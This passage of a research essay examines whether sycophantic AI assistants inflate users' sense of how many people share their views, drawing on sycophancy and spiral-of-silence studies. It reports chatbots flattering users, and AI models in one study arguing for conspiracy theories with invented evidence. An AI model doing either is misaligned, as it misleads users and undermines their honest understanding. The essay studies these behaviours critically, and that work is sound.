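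Across this study and two earlier experiments, each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI went with a further fall of about 2 points. But even people with fairly low trust came down by nearly 11 points.

### Questions about other people

Of these researchers, only Costello and colleagues report asking participants what other people think. Before the dialogue in the second experiment, participants used a slider from 0 ("none of them") to 100 ("all of them") to show how many of their friends or family had ever told them they agreed with the theory. A belief that everyone close to you shares ought to be harder to give up, since dropping it means disagreeing with them.

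The dialogue may well have reduced belief less among participants who reported more agreement around them, but the data don't establish this. The estimated reduction was 6.5 points smaller at the "all" end of the slider than at the "none" end (0.065 per slider point), with a plausible range from 19 points smaller to 6 points larger. Among the quarter of participants with the most agreement around them, the dialogue still lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to an unrelated chat, compared with about 13 for participants overall. Costello and colleagues correctly emphasise that socially shared beliefs moved substantially.

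Participants answered the question only once, and it was about their friends and relatives, not the public, so it can't show whether the dialogue changed anyone's sense of how common the theory is. Someone whose belief fell from 80 to 66 may have continued to think that most Americans believed the theory.

Rathje and colleagues had participants compare themselves with others on personal traits, not opinions. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people were more inclined to see themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. It isn't clear whether this would raise or lower Nora's estimate of public support. Thinking herself unusually perceptive could make her feel more alone in her view, but the overconfident conspiracy believers in Pennycook's studies most overestimated how many people agreed with them.

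## The direct test: estimates of others' choices after a chat

In one experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann asked people to estimate what others had chosen, right after a chat with an agreeable assistant. They collected about 15,000 estimates, a third of them from people who had made the same decision without a chat. They were mainly studying the choices themselves, and they report the estimates only in a footnote and an appendix. The estimates give the hypothesis little support, although the decisions were very different from a fringe opinion about cash.

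### Ten decisions each

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. They took the set from earlier work in economics, so they could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. Seven of the 30 decisions have a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Most of the others depend on preference, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or whether to support a bill that would raise every household's income by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation.

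In the gift decision, participants first said whether they were leaning towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". Some then went straight to their final choice. Others first spent two and a half to four minutes discussing it with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The default version had instructions to hold a friendly, concise conversation. The more agreeable version had the same instructions plus a sentence telling it to help users feel confident in the way they were leaning. Every participant made at least three decisions under each of the three conditions, in random order.

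After choosing an amount, participants rated how certain they were about whether the right gift was above or below $1.50. They then estimated what share of the other participants had sent more than $1.50. Each participant earned 25 cents if one of their estimates, picked at random, was within five percentage points of the truth.

The default assistant was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the way the user was leaning, compared with 77% for the more agreeable version. The default assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when that argument supported the user's leaning than when it didn't, so the imbalance was not simply due to one side having more arguments available.

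### The gap in choices

If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, chats should drive the two sides apart. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann fitted the following equation, in which "up" means leaning towards the larger answer and "down" towards the smaller one:

choice = α + β₀ × Up + β₁ × Chat × Up + β₂ × Chat × Down + error

Up equals 1 for people leaning up and 0 for everyone else, Down is the reverse, and Chat equals 1 for people who talked to the assistant. Without a chat, α is the average choice of people leaning down, and β₀ is how much higher the average is for people leaning up. The chat changes the average choice by β₁ for people leaning up and by β₂ for people leaning down. The gap between the two sides therefore changes by β₁ − β₂, which the researchers call the change in divergence. A positive value means the chat moved the two sides further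 apart.

The decisions involve dollars, hours and percentages, so the researchers put them on a common scale by dividing each answer by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the control group's answers to that question. After a default chat, people leaning up chose 0.113 standard deviations lower and people leaning down chose 0.103 higher. The gap therefore narrowed by 0.216, about a fifth of the 1.03 that separated the two sides without a chat. The more agreeable assistant left the gap roughly where it was (−0.033, which could easily be chance). The extra agreeableness cancelled most of the narrowing but did not widen the gap.

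Of 249 researchers who forecast the result, 85% correctly predicted that the default assistant would be sycophantic. But 82% thought that chats with a sycophantic assistant would widen the gap, and only 10% expected it to narrow by as much as it did. The survey mentioned sycophancy before asking for forecasts, which may have made the forecasts more pessimistic.

The chatbots in the experiment were not unusually restrained either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three quarters were less one-sided than the experiment's default assistant, and none was as one-sided as the more agreeable version of that assistant. There was no significant trend in one-sidedness since 2024. These figures cover only first replies, so models may still differ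 in how much they give in to users during a long conversation.

Participants found the more agreeable assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default. Cheng's and Rathje's participants preferred agreeable chatbots, but they were comparing them with critical ones. People may like about as much agreement as default assistants already give them.

### The gap in estimates

The same equation applies to the other two measures, with choice replaced by people's certainty that the larger answer was right or by their estimate of how many others had chosen it. All figures below are in standard deviations. Those in brackets come from a version with "fixed effects", which adjusts for differences between decisions and for some people's tendency to give high or low answers throughout.

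| Answer | Gap between the two sides without a chat | Change after a default chat | Change after a more agreeable chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice | 1.03 | −0.216 (−0.207) | −0.033 (−0.035) |
| Certainty | 0.80 | −0.072 (−0.052) | +0.120 (+0.116) |
| Estimate of others | 0.55 | −0.068 (−0.112) | −0.020 (−0.004) |

The 0.55 in the bottom row measures the false consensus effect. People leaning towards a large gift estimated that large gifts were more common than people leaning towards a small gift did, even though accurate estimates were rewarded.

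Talking to the default assistant made this effect smaller. The gap in estimates shrank by about a fifth with the adjustment, much as the gap in choices did, and by an eighth without it, though the unadjusted drop is not quite significant. Conlon and Schwardmann infer that participants treated the chat as information about what others would choose. But the averages also fit another explanation, that participants changed their own minds and then assumed others would choose the same, as people usually do.

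These gaps can be converted into perceived consensus, which is the estimated share of large gifts for someone leaning towards a large gift and the remaining share for someone leaning towards a small one. A change in the gap is the sum of the two sides' changes in perceived consensus, so half of it is the change for a typical person. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an invented figure), the default chat lowered people's estimate of support for their original leaning by about one point.

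The more agreeable assistant provides the closest thing to a direct test of the hypothesis, and its effect on users' estimates of others' choices was almost exactly zero. It did make the two sides more certain of their opposite leanings.

### What the null result excludes

An effect of zero means little if the experiment was too small to detect a real one. The adjusted figure of −0.004 has a standard error of 0.038, so its 95% confidence interval is:

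−0.004 ± 1.96 × 0.038 = −0.08 to +0.07

The gap without a chat was 0.56 in this version of the analysis, so the more agreeable assistant plausibly widened the false consensus effect by at most an eighth (0.07 / 0.56). This is 0.035 standard deviations per person, or just under one percentage point if the standard deviation is 25 points. By comparison, reading three statements from the New Jersey homeowner Jim instead of one raised students' estimates by 9 points.

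This rules out a large effect from one short chat about a decision of this kind, but a small effect could still accumulate over many chats. If each one added 0.9 points and the effect didn't wear off, ten chats would raise Nora's estimate from 20% to 29%.

The result also bears on how much conviction raises perceived consensus, which is b in the formula for Nora's estimate. Without a chat, the gap in estimates was about 0.65 times the gap in certainty. If added certainty raised estimates at that rate, the extra 0.116 in certainty would have widened the gap in estimates by 0.076, which is just outside the interval. So b is probably smaller than the correlation between certainty and estimates suggests, or something else about the agreeable chat lowered estimates. This is only weak evidence, since the 0.116 is itself uncertain.

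Comparing the two assistants supports the hypothesis more strongly. With the adjustment, the gap in estimates was 0.108 wider after the more agreeable chat than after the default one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 3% of the time. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.048 and not significant. Both analyses are legitimate because of random assignment. Such adjustments usually make estimates more precise, but here the standard errors hardly changed, so there is no strong reason to trust the larger figure over the smaller.

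If the difference is real, extra agreement raises perceived consensus compared with a less agreeable conversation, but not compared with no conversation. Nora's estimate might then be higher than it would have been after talking to a fair adviser, but no higher than if she hadn't talked to anyone.

### Do users allow for the flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery from assistants and correct for it. They express this idea in a small mathematical model of choices.

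Ruth is leaning towards giving away $2.00 of her $3 and Tom towards giving $0.50. The assistant's best answer is $1.20, but it shifts its advice by 40 cents in whichever direction the user is leaning, so it suggests $1.60 to Ruth and $0.80 to Tom. Both of them expect a shift of 40 cents and undo it, which brings them back to $1.20. If each gives that figure a weight of one fifth and their own leaning the rest, Ruth gives $1.84 and Tom gives $0.64. The gap between them has fallen from $1.50 to $1.20. In general:

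change in gap = w × (2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − original gap)

Here w is the weight they give the advice. When the actual shift equals the expected one, the gap always narrows, however sycophantic the assistant is. But if the assistant shifts its advice by $1.15 while Ruth and Tom still expect 40 cents, the change in the gap is 0.2 × (2 × 0.75 − 1.50), which is zero. The model can therefore reproduce both the narrowing after the default chat and the unchanged gap after the more agreeable one. It would also apply to estimates of other people if users also treated the corrected advice as evidence of what others would choose.

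But the narrowing doesn't prove that anyone corrects for flattery. If Ruth and Tom took the suggestions of $1.60 and $0.80 at face value, they would give $1.92 and $0.56, and the gap would still shrink by 14 cents. Slanted advice brings two sides closer as long as the suggestions they get are closer together than their original views.

Better evidence for the correction comes from experienced users, who should know how much flattery to expect. Among people who used AI at least weekly, the default chat narrowed the gap in choices by 0.260, compared with 0.096 among the rest. This fits the correction, but in the model, expecting the right amount of flattery gives experienced users the same advantage with any assistant, and they had no advantage with the more agreeable one (−0.032 and −0.034). The numbers are noisy, but they look more like a difference in w, with frequent users giving the advice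 more weight. That would matter with the default assistant and hardly at all with one whose advice leaves the gap unchanged. Frequent users also found the chats considerably more useful, as one would expect if they gave the advice more weight.

Other evidence on whether users correct for flattery is mixed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes Reddit users who no longer knew which of an assistant's replies to believe because it agreed with everything. Others took the same behaviour for friendliness and valued it as emotional support. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a chatbot that reinforced their opinion more than one that opposed it (average ratings of 5.17 and 4.56). A balanced chatbot scored 5.49. If people fully corrected for flattery, they should have little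 reason to trust the agreeable chatbot more than the opposing one.

Cheng and colleagues found no sign that people correct more for flattery from a machine than from a person. Nor did people's existing use of AI significantly change how much sycophancy raised their trust in a model. People can enjoy flattery while discounting it, but the rise in trust suggests that they weren't discounting it here.

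A simpler explanation for the unchanged estimates is that participants may never have thought a chatbot's opinion of their gift was evidence of what 1,500 strangers would give, and so had nothing to correct. The two explanations predict different outcomes for Nora if an assistant tells her outright that many people agree with her, because the assistant would then be making that connection for her.

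### Praise that sets people apart

Flattery could even lower perceived consensus. Suppose an assistant tells Nora that she has seen something about cash that most people miss. If she believes it, she should conclude that few people agree with her. Then d, the direct effect of the agreement on her estimate in the earlier formula, would be negative, and the result could be false uniqueness.

There is some reason to expect this. Rathje's participants rated themselves further above average after an agreeable chat, and the chatbots in the delusional conversations often told users that they were unique. A fall from 20% to 15% would halve Nora's error, though a fall to 5% would leave her underestimating her support. People in the majority who already underestimate their numbers would become less accurate.

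Perceived consensus fell after the default chat, but flattery is an unlikely cause. The more agreeable assistant flattered users more in all 30 tasks. If flattery lowered users' estimates, this assistant should have lowered them further, but it didn't. The confidence interval excludes a narrowing of more than about a seventh of the original gap. However, an average near zero can't rule out that agreement raised estimates while praise lowered them by a similar amount.

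The praise was also mild. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 means neither critical nor flattering, human raters gave the default assistant about 5.4 and the more agreeable one about 6.1. The praise was mostly for being reasonable. For example, the assistant told one participant who leaned towards sharing a contest prize that this sounded like "a considerate decision". Calling a choice sensible may suggest that other sensible people make it too, whereas calling an idea brilliant suggests that few others share it. The effect on perceived consensus may depend more on which kind of praise an assistant mostly gives than on how warm the praise is.

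### How far this is from a fringe opinion

For most of the 30 decisions, people were split roughly evenly. The experiment therefore can't show how an AI's agreement affects someone whose view only one person in ten shares, and who has far more room to overestimate support for it. Combining both sides into one measure could also hide an effect on a small minority.

The subjects were also new to the participants. Few people have a settled view on how many gallons of cola an imaginary business should produce, and they are unlikely to choose friends based on it. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement may do more to confirm people's views where their identity is involved. The default chat narrowed choices less on the tasks they classed as moral, which included the income bill, and the effect on those tasks was not significant. The difference from the other tasks could be due to chance, and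 they don't report estimates of other people's choices separately for moral and other tasks.

Participants estimated the choices of other participants, who faced the same decision on the same terms, whereas Nora has to estimate the views of a whole country, most of which has never considered the question. In some tasks, the decision itself also involved guessing what others would do. In one chat about paying into a shared fund, a user said that people had been less than generous in the past. The more agreeable assistant called this experience "a valuable guide", and the user contributed nothing. The assistant was agreeing with a belief about other people, which it would rarely have reason to do in a conversation about tax evasion and robbery.

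The chats were also short, averaging three minutes and about 165 words from the assistant, and participants gave their estimates immediately afterwards. If an opinion comes to seem more popular once people forget where they heard it, as in the Princeton experiment, estimates taken that early would not show the increase.

### Neighbouring studies

No other experiment appears to have measured perceived consensus after a conversation with an agreeable assistant, though several came close. Naveed and Fain, for example, asked participants after their policy chats how far they agreed with a statement, how confident they were, and whether the model had treated their viewpoint respectfully.

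*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* measures perceived consensus, but its participants read social media posts promoting a false claim instead of chatting with an AI. When the posts were varied AI paraphrases of one message, participants rated consensus for the claim 1.7 points higher than a control group did. Identical copies raised the rating by 1.2 points, which was not significant, and the two kinds of post did not differ significantly. These readers saw what looked like many people agreeing, whereas Nora knows she is talking to a single assistant.

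*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had 500 people estimate the other political party's attitudes to environmental policy, talk to a chatbot for ten minutes, and estimate again. The chatbot played a typical member of that party, not an agreeable assistant. Participants' accuracy improved by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Democrats, who had started with larger errors, improved more than Republicans. So a single short chat can change what people think a group believes, at least when the chatbot speaks for that group and the user has set out to learn about it.

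## From perceived support to speaking out

The best available experiment gives little reason to think that an agreeable assistant would raise Nora's estimate of public support for abolishing cash. If one did, other people would notice only if she then spoke up more. A well-known theory of public opinion predicts that she would, and decades of research suggest that perceived support does make people more willing to speak out, though usually only slightly.

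### The spiral of silence

The German pollster Noëlle-Neumann (1974), in *La spirale du silence*, described a process that feeds on itself:

1. People watch their surroundings to see which opinions are common and, above all, which are gaining ground.
2. They fear isolation, so they compare what they see with their own opinion.
3. Those who think their side is winning speak freely, while those who think it is losing keep quiet.
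4. Everyone then hears more of the first opinion and less of the second, so the gap looks wider than it is, and the process repeats.

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann found an early description of the spiral of silence in Tocqueville, who wrote that French believers before the Revolution were more afraid of being isolated than of being wrong. They joined the crowd without sharing its opinions, so a view held by only part of the nation came to look like everyone's.

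Her own evidence came from surveys of West Germans, mostly in 1971 and 1972. Respondents imagined that passengers on a long train journey had begun to discuss a controversial subject, and said whether they would join in. Among respondents who thought the country was moving towards socialism, those who welcomed this were more willing to talk than those who feared it, even though the fearful group was larger. The difference appeared whether or not respondents were interested in politics.

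Noëlle-Neumann thought that expectations about the future mattered even more than the present balance of opinion. Her theory predicts that people will speak out if they think their view is rare now but will soon be common. An assistant could therefore embolden users without changing how many people they think agree with them now, for example by promising them future recognition, as one chatbot did in the conversations that Moore and colleagues analysed.

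Some people speak out regardless of how much support they think they have. On two of the twelve subjects in the surveys, minorities of 17% to 25% were at least as willing to talk as the majorities. These minorities opposed West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, or supported the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss. Noëlle-Neumann suggested that a long struggle can reduce a minority to a "hard core" that will neither conform nor keep quiet. Most members of a hard core sustain this by choosing like-minded company and media, and an agreeable assistant could now be part of that company.

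She later described a second such group, the avant-garde. *Spiral of Silence*, Griffin's textbook chapter on the theory, describes them as artists, intellectuals and reformers who can bear isolation because they are convinced that they are ahead of their time. An assistant that told Nora she had seen what most people miss might make her more like them. She would then speak more while feeling more alone, the opposite of what the hypothesis about perceived consensus assumes.

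### How well the theory has held up

In 1997, Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan combined 17 studies of whether people say they are more willing to speak when they think others agree with them. Griffin reports that the average correlation was only 0.05. In a larger meta-analysis, *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018), Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. That is about what we would see if 55% of people who felt supported spoke up, compared with 45% of people who didn't feel supported. The link was no weaker online than offline.

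The link between perceived support and speaking out was much stronger, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about obtrusive issues, meaning those they experience directly. Cash is one, since everyone has to pay for things. If the pattern applies to Nora, her willingness to raise the subject should depend more on perceived support when she is with her brother than when she is with a stranger on a train.

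These correlations allow a rough estimate for the last step of the chain. Suppose an assistant raises Nora's estimate of support by 10 points, and that people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier. Her estimate has then risen by 0.4 standard deviations. If 40% of people speak up about a subject like this, the standard deviation of speaking (counted as 100 for yes and 0 for no) is 49 points. The expected change in her chance of speaking is:

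0.4 × 0.10 × 49 = 2 percentage points

With the higher correlation, it would be about 7 points. Both figures assume that perceived support causes the entire link, which favors the hypothesis.

One objection to the theory is that researchers often assumed, without measuring it, that silent people feared isolation. People may also keep quiet because they are shy, uninterested or reluctant to embarrass someone. Noëlle-Neumann relied on Asch's conformity experiments, in which participants often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. But Griffin points out that participants could withstand the group if just one other person shared their judgement. An assistant might give Nora similar support without making her think that her view is common. Unlike the ally in Asch's experiments, though, the assistant won't be in the room to speak up when her colleagues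 disagree.

Another objection is that the train question is hypothetical. Scheufele and colleagues instead invited people to a real discussion group about biotechnology. Perceived public opinion predicted their willingness to take part much better than it had in the 17 earlier studies, so hypothetical questions may understate the effect.

The theory also concentrates on mass media and the mood of the nation. In *Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks*, Eilders, Gerads and colleagues (2022) call its relative neglect of people's immediate surroundings one of its best-known weaknesses. They expect acquaintances to disagree with us more often than close friends do, but with less at stake. Willingness to speak can vary strongly with the opinions of people nearby. In a Pew Research Center survey about Edward Snowden's leaks of US surveillance secrets, those who felt that their co-workers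 agreed with them were about three times as likely to say they would join a conversation at work. On Facebook, people who thought their network agreed were about twice as likely to join in. If Nora's assistant raised her estimate for the country but not for her office, she might say no more at work than before.

Most studies also collect data only once, so they can't show a spiral. In *Observing the “spiral” in the spiral of silence*, Matthes used three waves of a survey about unemployment to relate changes in the perceived climate of opinion to changes in what people said. The results supported the theory's claim that silencing develops over time, but few other studies have tested this.

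### Unspoken opinions on Reddit

*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) suggests a larger effect among people who discuss politics online. The study surveyed active members of twelve political communities on Reddit. Because the opinions people withhold don't appear in posts, a language model was used to propose controversial topics, and community members checked that these were suitable for discussion. For each topic, participants chose which of two viewpoints they agreed with, said whether they thought most members agreed too, and rated how likely they would be to post the viewpoint under their main account if nobody had yet done so.

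Participants said they were not likely to post in 72.1% of responses when they thought they were in the minority, and in 52.8% when they thought they were in the majority. Most people keep quiet most of the time, so only the 19-point difference can reflect a spiral of silence.

The participants were, on average, half as likely to say they would probably post when they thought they were in the minority. This figure is the average of the ratios for each topic. With all topics pooled, they said they would probably post in 27.9% of responses when they felt in the minority and 47.2% when they felt in the majority, a ratio of 59%. The gap was widest for affirmative action, where people who felt in the majority were about four times as likely to say they would. On the ethics of drone warfare, people who felt in the minority were more willing to post.

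The 439 responses came from only 58 people and concerned imagined posts. The study also provides little evidence about fringe opinions, because the viewpoints represented the two main sides of familiar debates, such as abortion rights and universal healthcare, and Zhao and colleagues removed responses in which participants thought the community shouldn't allow the view. A conservative in a liberal community, for example, may feel outnumbered there while agreeing with nearly half the country.

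Participants were also more willing to post minority views in communities they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed a larger share of posts. The researchers had expected active moderation to make people feel safer.

### Learning that others agree

A correlation between perceived support and speech can arise in several ways. Talkative people may hear more agreement, or confident people may be more likely to assume that others agree. The Journalist's Resource, summarising one study, reports that people who trusted their neighbours often assumed that others shared their opinions and were more willing to express them. Trust might have increased both their perceived support and their willingness to speak.

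Experiments give better evidence of cause. In the 2020 paper *From Extreme to Mainstream*, the economists Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin found that Donald Trump's rise in popularity and eventual victory made people more willing to express xenophobic views in public. An unexpected sign of support can apparently lead people to voice opinions they had kept to themselves. But an election is far stronger evidence of public opinion than an assistant's agreement, and a user may well see the difference.

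Accurate information can have similar effects when people underestimate their support. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) cites studies of such cases, involving gender norms and student drinking, in which people's behaviour changed quickly once they learned what others privately believed. Nora overestimates her support, so accurate information should make her more cautious, if it changes what she does at all.

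### A thousand people and a rare view

A simple example shows what the theory predicts if assistants make people with a rare view think they are in the majority. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people hold the view, and people speak up half the time when they think most others agree with them and a quarter of the time when they don't. This ratio matches the Reddit result that people who think they are in the minority are half as likely to post.

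| What people believe | Holders who speak | Others who speak | Holders' share of the voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the view is rare | 25 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 5.3% |
| Each side thinks it is the majority | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 10.0% |
| Everyone thinks the view is the majority's | 50 of 100 | 225 of 900 | 18.2% |

When everyone knows the view is rare, the people who hold it speak up less often than others, so it sounds about half as common as it is. If they all come to think they are in the majority, they speak at the same rate as everyone else, and their share of the voices rises to 10%, the same as their share of the population. The other 900 people then get a more accurate picture of public opinion because those who hold the view are mistaken about it.

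The view sounds more common than it is only if its holders speak at a higher rate than others. This can happen because the others fall silent, as in the last row, or because the holders speak unusually often. If all 100 holders belonged to the hard core and always spoke, they would also supply 18% of the voices, even if the others did not fall silent. In practice, a few people who post every day could have the same effect.

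Assistants would probably produce a much smaller change than the table suggests, because many holders don't discuss opinions with one. The rough estimate given earlier for the British public was that 9% do. If 9% of holders did, and all of them came to feel they were in the majority, the holders' share of the voices would rise only from 5.3% to 5.7%. Some holders also feel they are in the majority already. Believers in conspiracy theories usually think that most people agree with them, so the theory predicts that they already speak out as a majority would.

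Agreeable assistants also make the last row of the table less likely, because they talk to the other 900 people too. If their agreement makes users think more people share their views, it should reassure the majority as well as the minority. That leads to the second row, where the view sounds as common as it is.

### When a minority silences a majority

The case in the last row of the table requires most people to misjudge their own side's support. Online discussions make this mistake easier. Zerback and Fawzi (2016), in *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence*, found that a fairly small number of online comments considerably changed people's estimates of public support for evicting violent immigrants. A minority can also silence people who know they are in the majority. The Free Speech Center's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence* describes how sharp attacks from an aggressive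 minority make speaking out riskier.

Banisch, Gaisbauer and Olbrich (2020), in *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes*, used a mathematical model to work out when a minority can win in this way. People in the model learn from reactions, with approval counting as +1, disapproval as −1 and silence as 0, and they speak more often when they expect a good reaction. In one example, 100 people hold one opinion and 200 hold the other. If everyone mixes at random, nearly all of the majority speaks and nearly all of the minority falls silent.

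The outcome changes when members of the minority have more contact with each other. When they have four times as many links among themselves, either side may silence the other, or both may speak, depending on who is speaking at the start. With about seven times as many links, the minority always speaks and the majority may fall silent. Members of the minority then hear mostly approval, while a member of the majority who speaks up faces vocal opponents and gets no support from silent allies.

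The majority in this example is only twice as large as the minority, and size makes a great difference. In the model, if speaking has no other cost, the average reaction to someone who speaks is:

(share of contacts on their side × share of those who speak) − (share on the other side × share of those who speak)

Suppose everyone in the minority speaks out. If two thirds of a majority member's contacts share their view, that member can expect more agreement than disagreement only when more than half of those like-minded contacts speak too (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3). If nine tenths share it, only about 11% of them need to speak (0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.1). A majority of nine tenths would recover even from complete silence. The worst average reaction its members could expect is −0.1, and with the settings that Banisch and colleagues used, 31% of people who expect that reaction will speak anyway, which is more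 than the 11% needed.

A minority of one in ten is therefore unlikely to silence the rest of a country, at least if people mix freely. Its members are more likely to silence others in places where they gather. If they make up a third of the commenters on a local news site, the other readers there face the same odds as the two-to-one majority.

The model also suggests how an assistant could keep a lone holder talking. If nine tenths of Nora's contacts disagree and everybody speaks, her average reaction is 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, and she should soon give up. Now suppose that a share x of her conversations about cash are with an assistant that always approves. Her average becomes:

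x − 0.8 × (1 − x)

This is positive once x exceeds 44%, so she might keep speaking to people if nearly half of her conversations were with the assistant and its approval encouraged her as much as a person's. But people don't pool all reactions in this way. She can surely distinguish the assistant from her colleagues, and may learn to discuss cash with the assistant instead because it approves.

### After talking to a chatbot

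Two experiments have tested how conversations with AI affect what people say afterwards, although neither measured perceived consensus. In the first, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps the environment. They spent about five minutes with a chatbot that supported their view, opposed it or gave both sides. Each then debated the question with a person who was secretly a member of the research team. This person disagreed using scripted arguments and gradually moved towards a consensus.

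Participants who had used the supportive chatbot were the most conciliatory in the debate, the opposite of what we would expect if agreement emboldens people. They expressed agreement with their opponent in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. Open disagreement was about equally rare in all three groups (12%, 11% and 14%). The researchers suggest that participants picked up the supportive chatbot's agreeable manner. People who feel secure in their view may also find it easier to concede a point.

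Only the difference between the supportive and opposing chatbots was statistically significant, and even that is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated 502 exchanges as independent although each participant contributed about six. The experiment also can't show whether agreement makes people more willing to enter a discussion, because everybody, including people who would never have mentioned the subject to a stranger, had to take part and continue until they reached a consensus.

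The second experiment did measure willingness to speak. In the last of four studies in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,272 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory wrote a social media post about it and said how likely they would be to share the post. Each then talked to one of four AI models, which was told to argue either for or against the theory and allowed to invent evidence. Afterwards, they wrote another post and again said how likely they would be to share it.

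| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (0–100 scale) | Change in share of people who would post in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 points |

Three of the models made people believe the theory much more, but none of the accompanying increases in willingness to post was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions and argued against the theory, which explains its negative figures. When the models were told to argue against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

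People can come to believe something without becoming much more willing to say it. Costello and colleagues point to earlier research showing that most people don't want to share false content and that doing so can damage their reputation. Participants may have believed a theory more but still expected others to think them foolish for sharing it. If so, their perceived consensus hadn't risen with their belief, but we can't check this because the researchers didn't ask about it. Willingness to post also changed for reasons other than belief, since arguments against a theory discouraged people from promoting it even when they didn't lower belief in it.

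These results may not carry over to Nora. The participants were undecided at the start and the models argued for a claim, whereas her assistant agrees with an opinion she already holds. Abolishing cash also doesn't carry the same stigma as a conspiracy theory. But the study is a reason not to assume that users who become more convinced of a view will speak out about it more.

### Language models that fall silent

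Researchers have also looked for spirals of silence in groups of language models. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated characters rated the same film one after another. When each character had a distinct background and saw the average of earlier ratings, an early majority tended to grow until most ratings agreed.

This resembles a spiral of silence, except that every character gave a rating. The models also can't lose friends by disagreeing, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's psychological explanation doesn't directly apply to models. A language model given an average of 8 may produce an 8 because the number is in its instructions, and that would not be evidence of whether a person would hide their dislike of the film.

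In the simulations by YS, groups of 20 characters discussed a policy. The researcher gave 16 of them a private opinion against it and told them that they wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of these 16 failed to oppose the policy openly. Without the instruction to fit in and the hints that others supported the policy, the range was still 52% to 92%, so the instructions don't fully explain the result. But the result varied by 30 or 40 points with the choice of model, so it can't be a measurement of human behaviour.

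The simulated groups also differed from people in how they reacted to dissent. When one character voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone shared them, seven of the eight models produced a wave of open opposition in at most 26% of discussions. Human societies sometimes change suddenly once people discover that others share their doubts, as happened before the fall of the Berlin Wall. Anyone relying on these models for predictions would probably conclude that an emboldened minority could almost never start such a wave.

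### When speaking up is good

Zhao and colleagues think people with minority opinions should speak up, except in cases such as hate speech and misinformation, whereas much of the worry about emboldened minorities assumes that they would do better to keep quiet. Minority opinions on Reddit often come from under-represented groups, or from moderates who think they are outnumbered, and their silence can make a community look more extreme than it is. On the large forum r/politics, 74.4% of shared links had a liberal slant, while 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal.

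Opinions also can't spread if nobody voices them. Noëlle-Neumann thought that only people who don't fear isolation can change public opinion, since everyone else waits to see which side is winning. If abolishing cash is a good idea, somebody has to argue for it while nine people in ten oppose it. A person who slightly overestimates her support may be more likely to speak up.

Much of the harm from this mistake falls on Nora herself. If she expects half her relatives at a family dinner to agree with her and none do, she may be embarrassed, or conclude that they are unusually backward. She may also correct her mistake, because their objections are better evidence of what people think than the assistant's compliments were. But that depends on her listening to them instead of going back to the assistant to hear why they were wrong.

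Online communities and AI assistants can encourage people with minority views without misleading them about how many others agree. Zhao and colleagues suggest that online communities make moderation more transparent and give positive feedback to posts that express diverse viewpoints. An assistant could tell Nora that only about a tenth of the country agrees with her, then help her prepare for the objections she is likely to hear.

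## How the effect could be measured

To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to compare people who discuss a fringe view with an assistant to similar people who don't. The conversations are fairly easy to run, but perceived consensus is harder to measure because the usual measures can give opposite results for the same people.

### Three measures

Suppose a survey has found how many adults in Nora's country support each of four proposals. Researchers then ask supporters and opponents to estimate those figures. The numbers in this example are invented.

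| Proposal | True support | Supporters' average estimate | Opponents' average estimate | Nora's view | Nora's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish cash | 10% | 25% | 20% | For | 20% |
| Ban cars from city centres | 20% | 40% | 30% | Against | 35% |
| Ban smoking in parks | 60% | 60% | 45% | Against | 55% |
| Free school meals | 80% | 65% | 45% | For | 70% |

The first measure is the false consensus effect:

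gap = supporters' average estimate − opponents' average estimate

It is 5 points for abolishing cash and 20 points for free school meals. The second measure compares an estimate with the truth:

error = estimate − true support

On average, supporters of abolishing cash overestimate support for their view by 15 points, and supporters of free school meals underestimate support for theirs by 15 points. The free school meals supporters have the larger gap but underestimate their support, while the cash abolition supporters have the smaller gap but estimate their support at more than twice its actual level.

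The third measure, which Krueger and Clement used, follows one person across many items. It is the correlation between holding a view (h, which is 1 for views the person holds and 0 for the rest) and the error in estimating its support (e):

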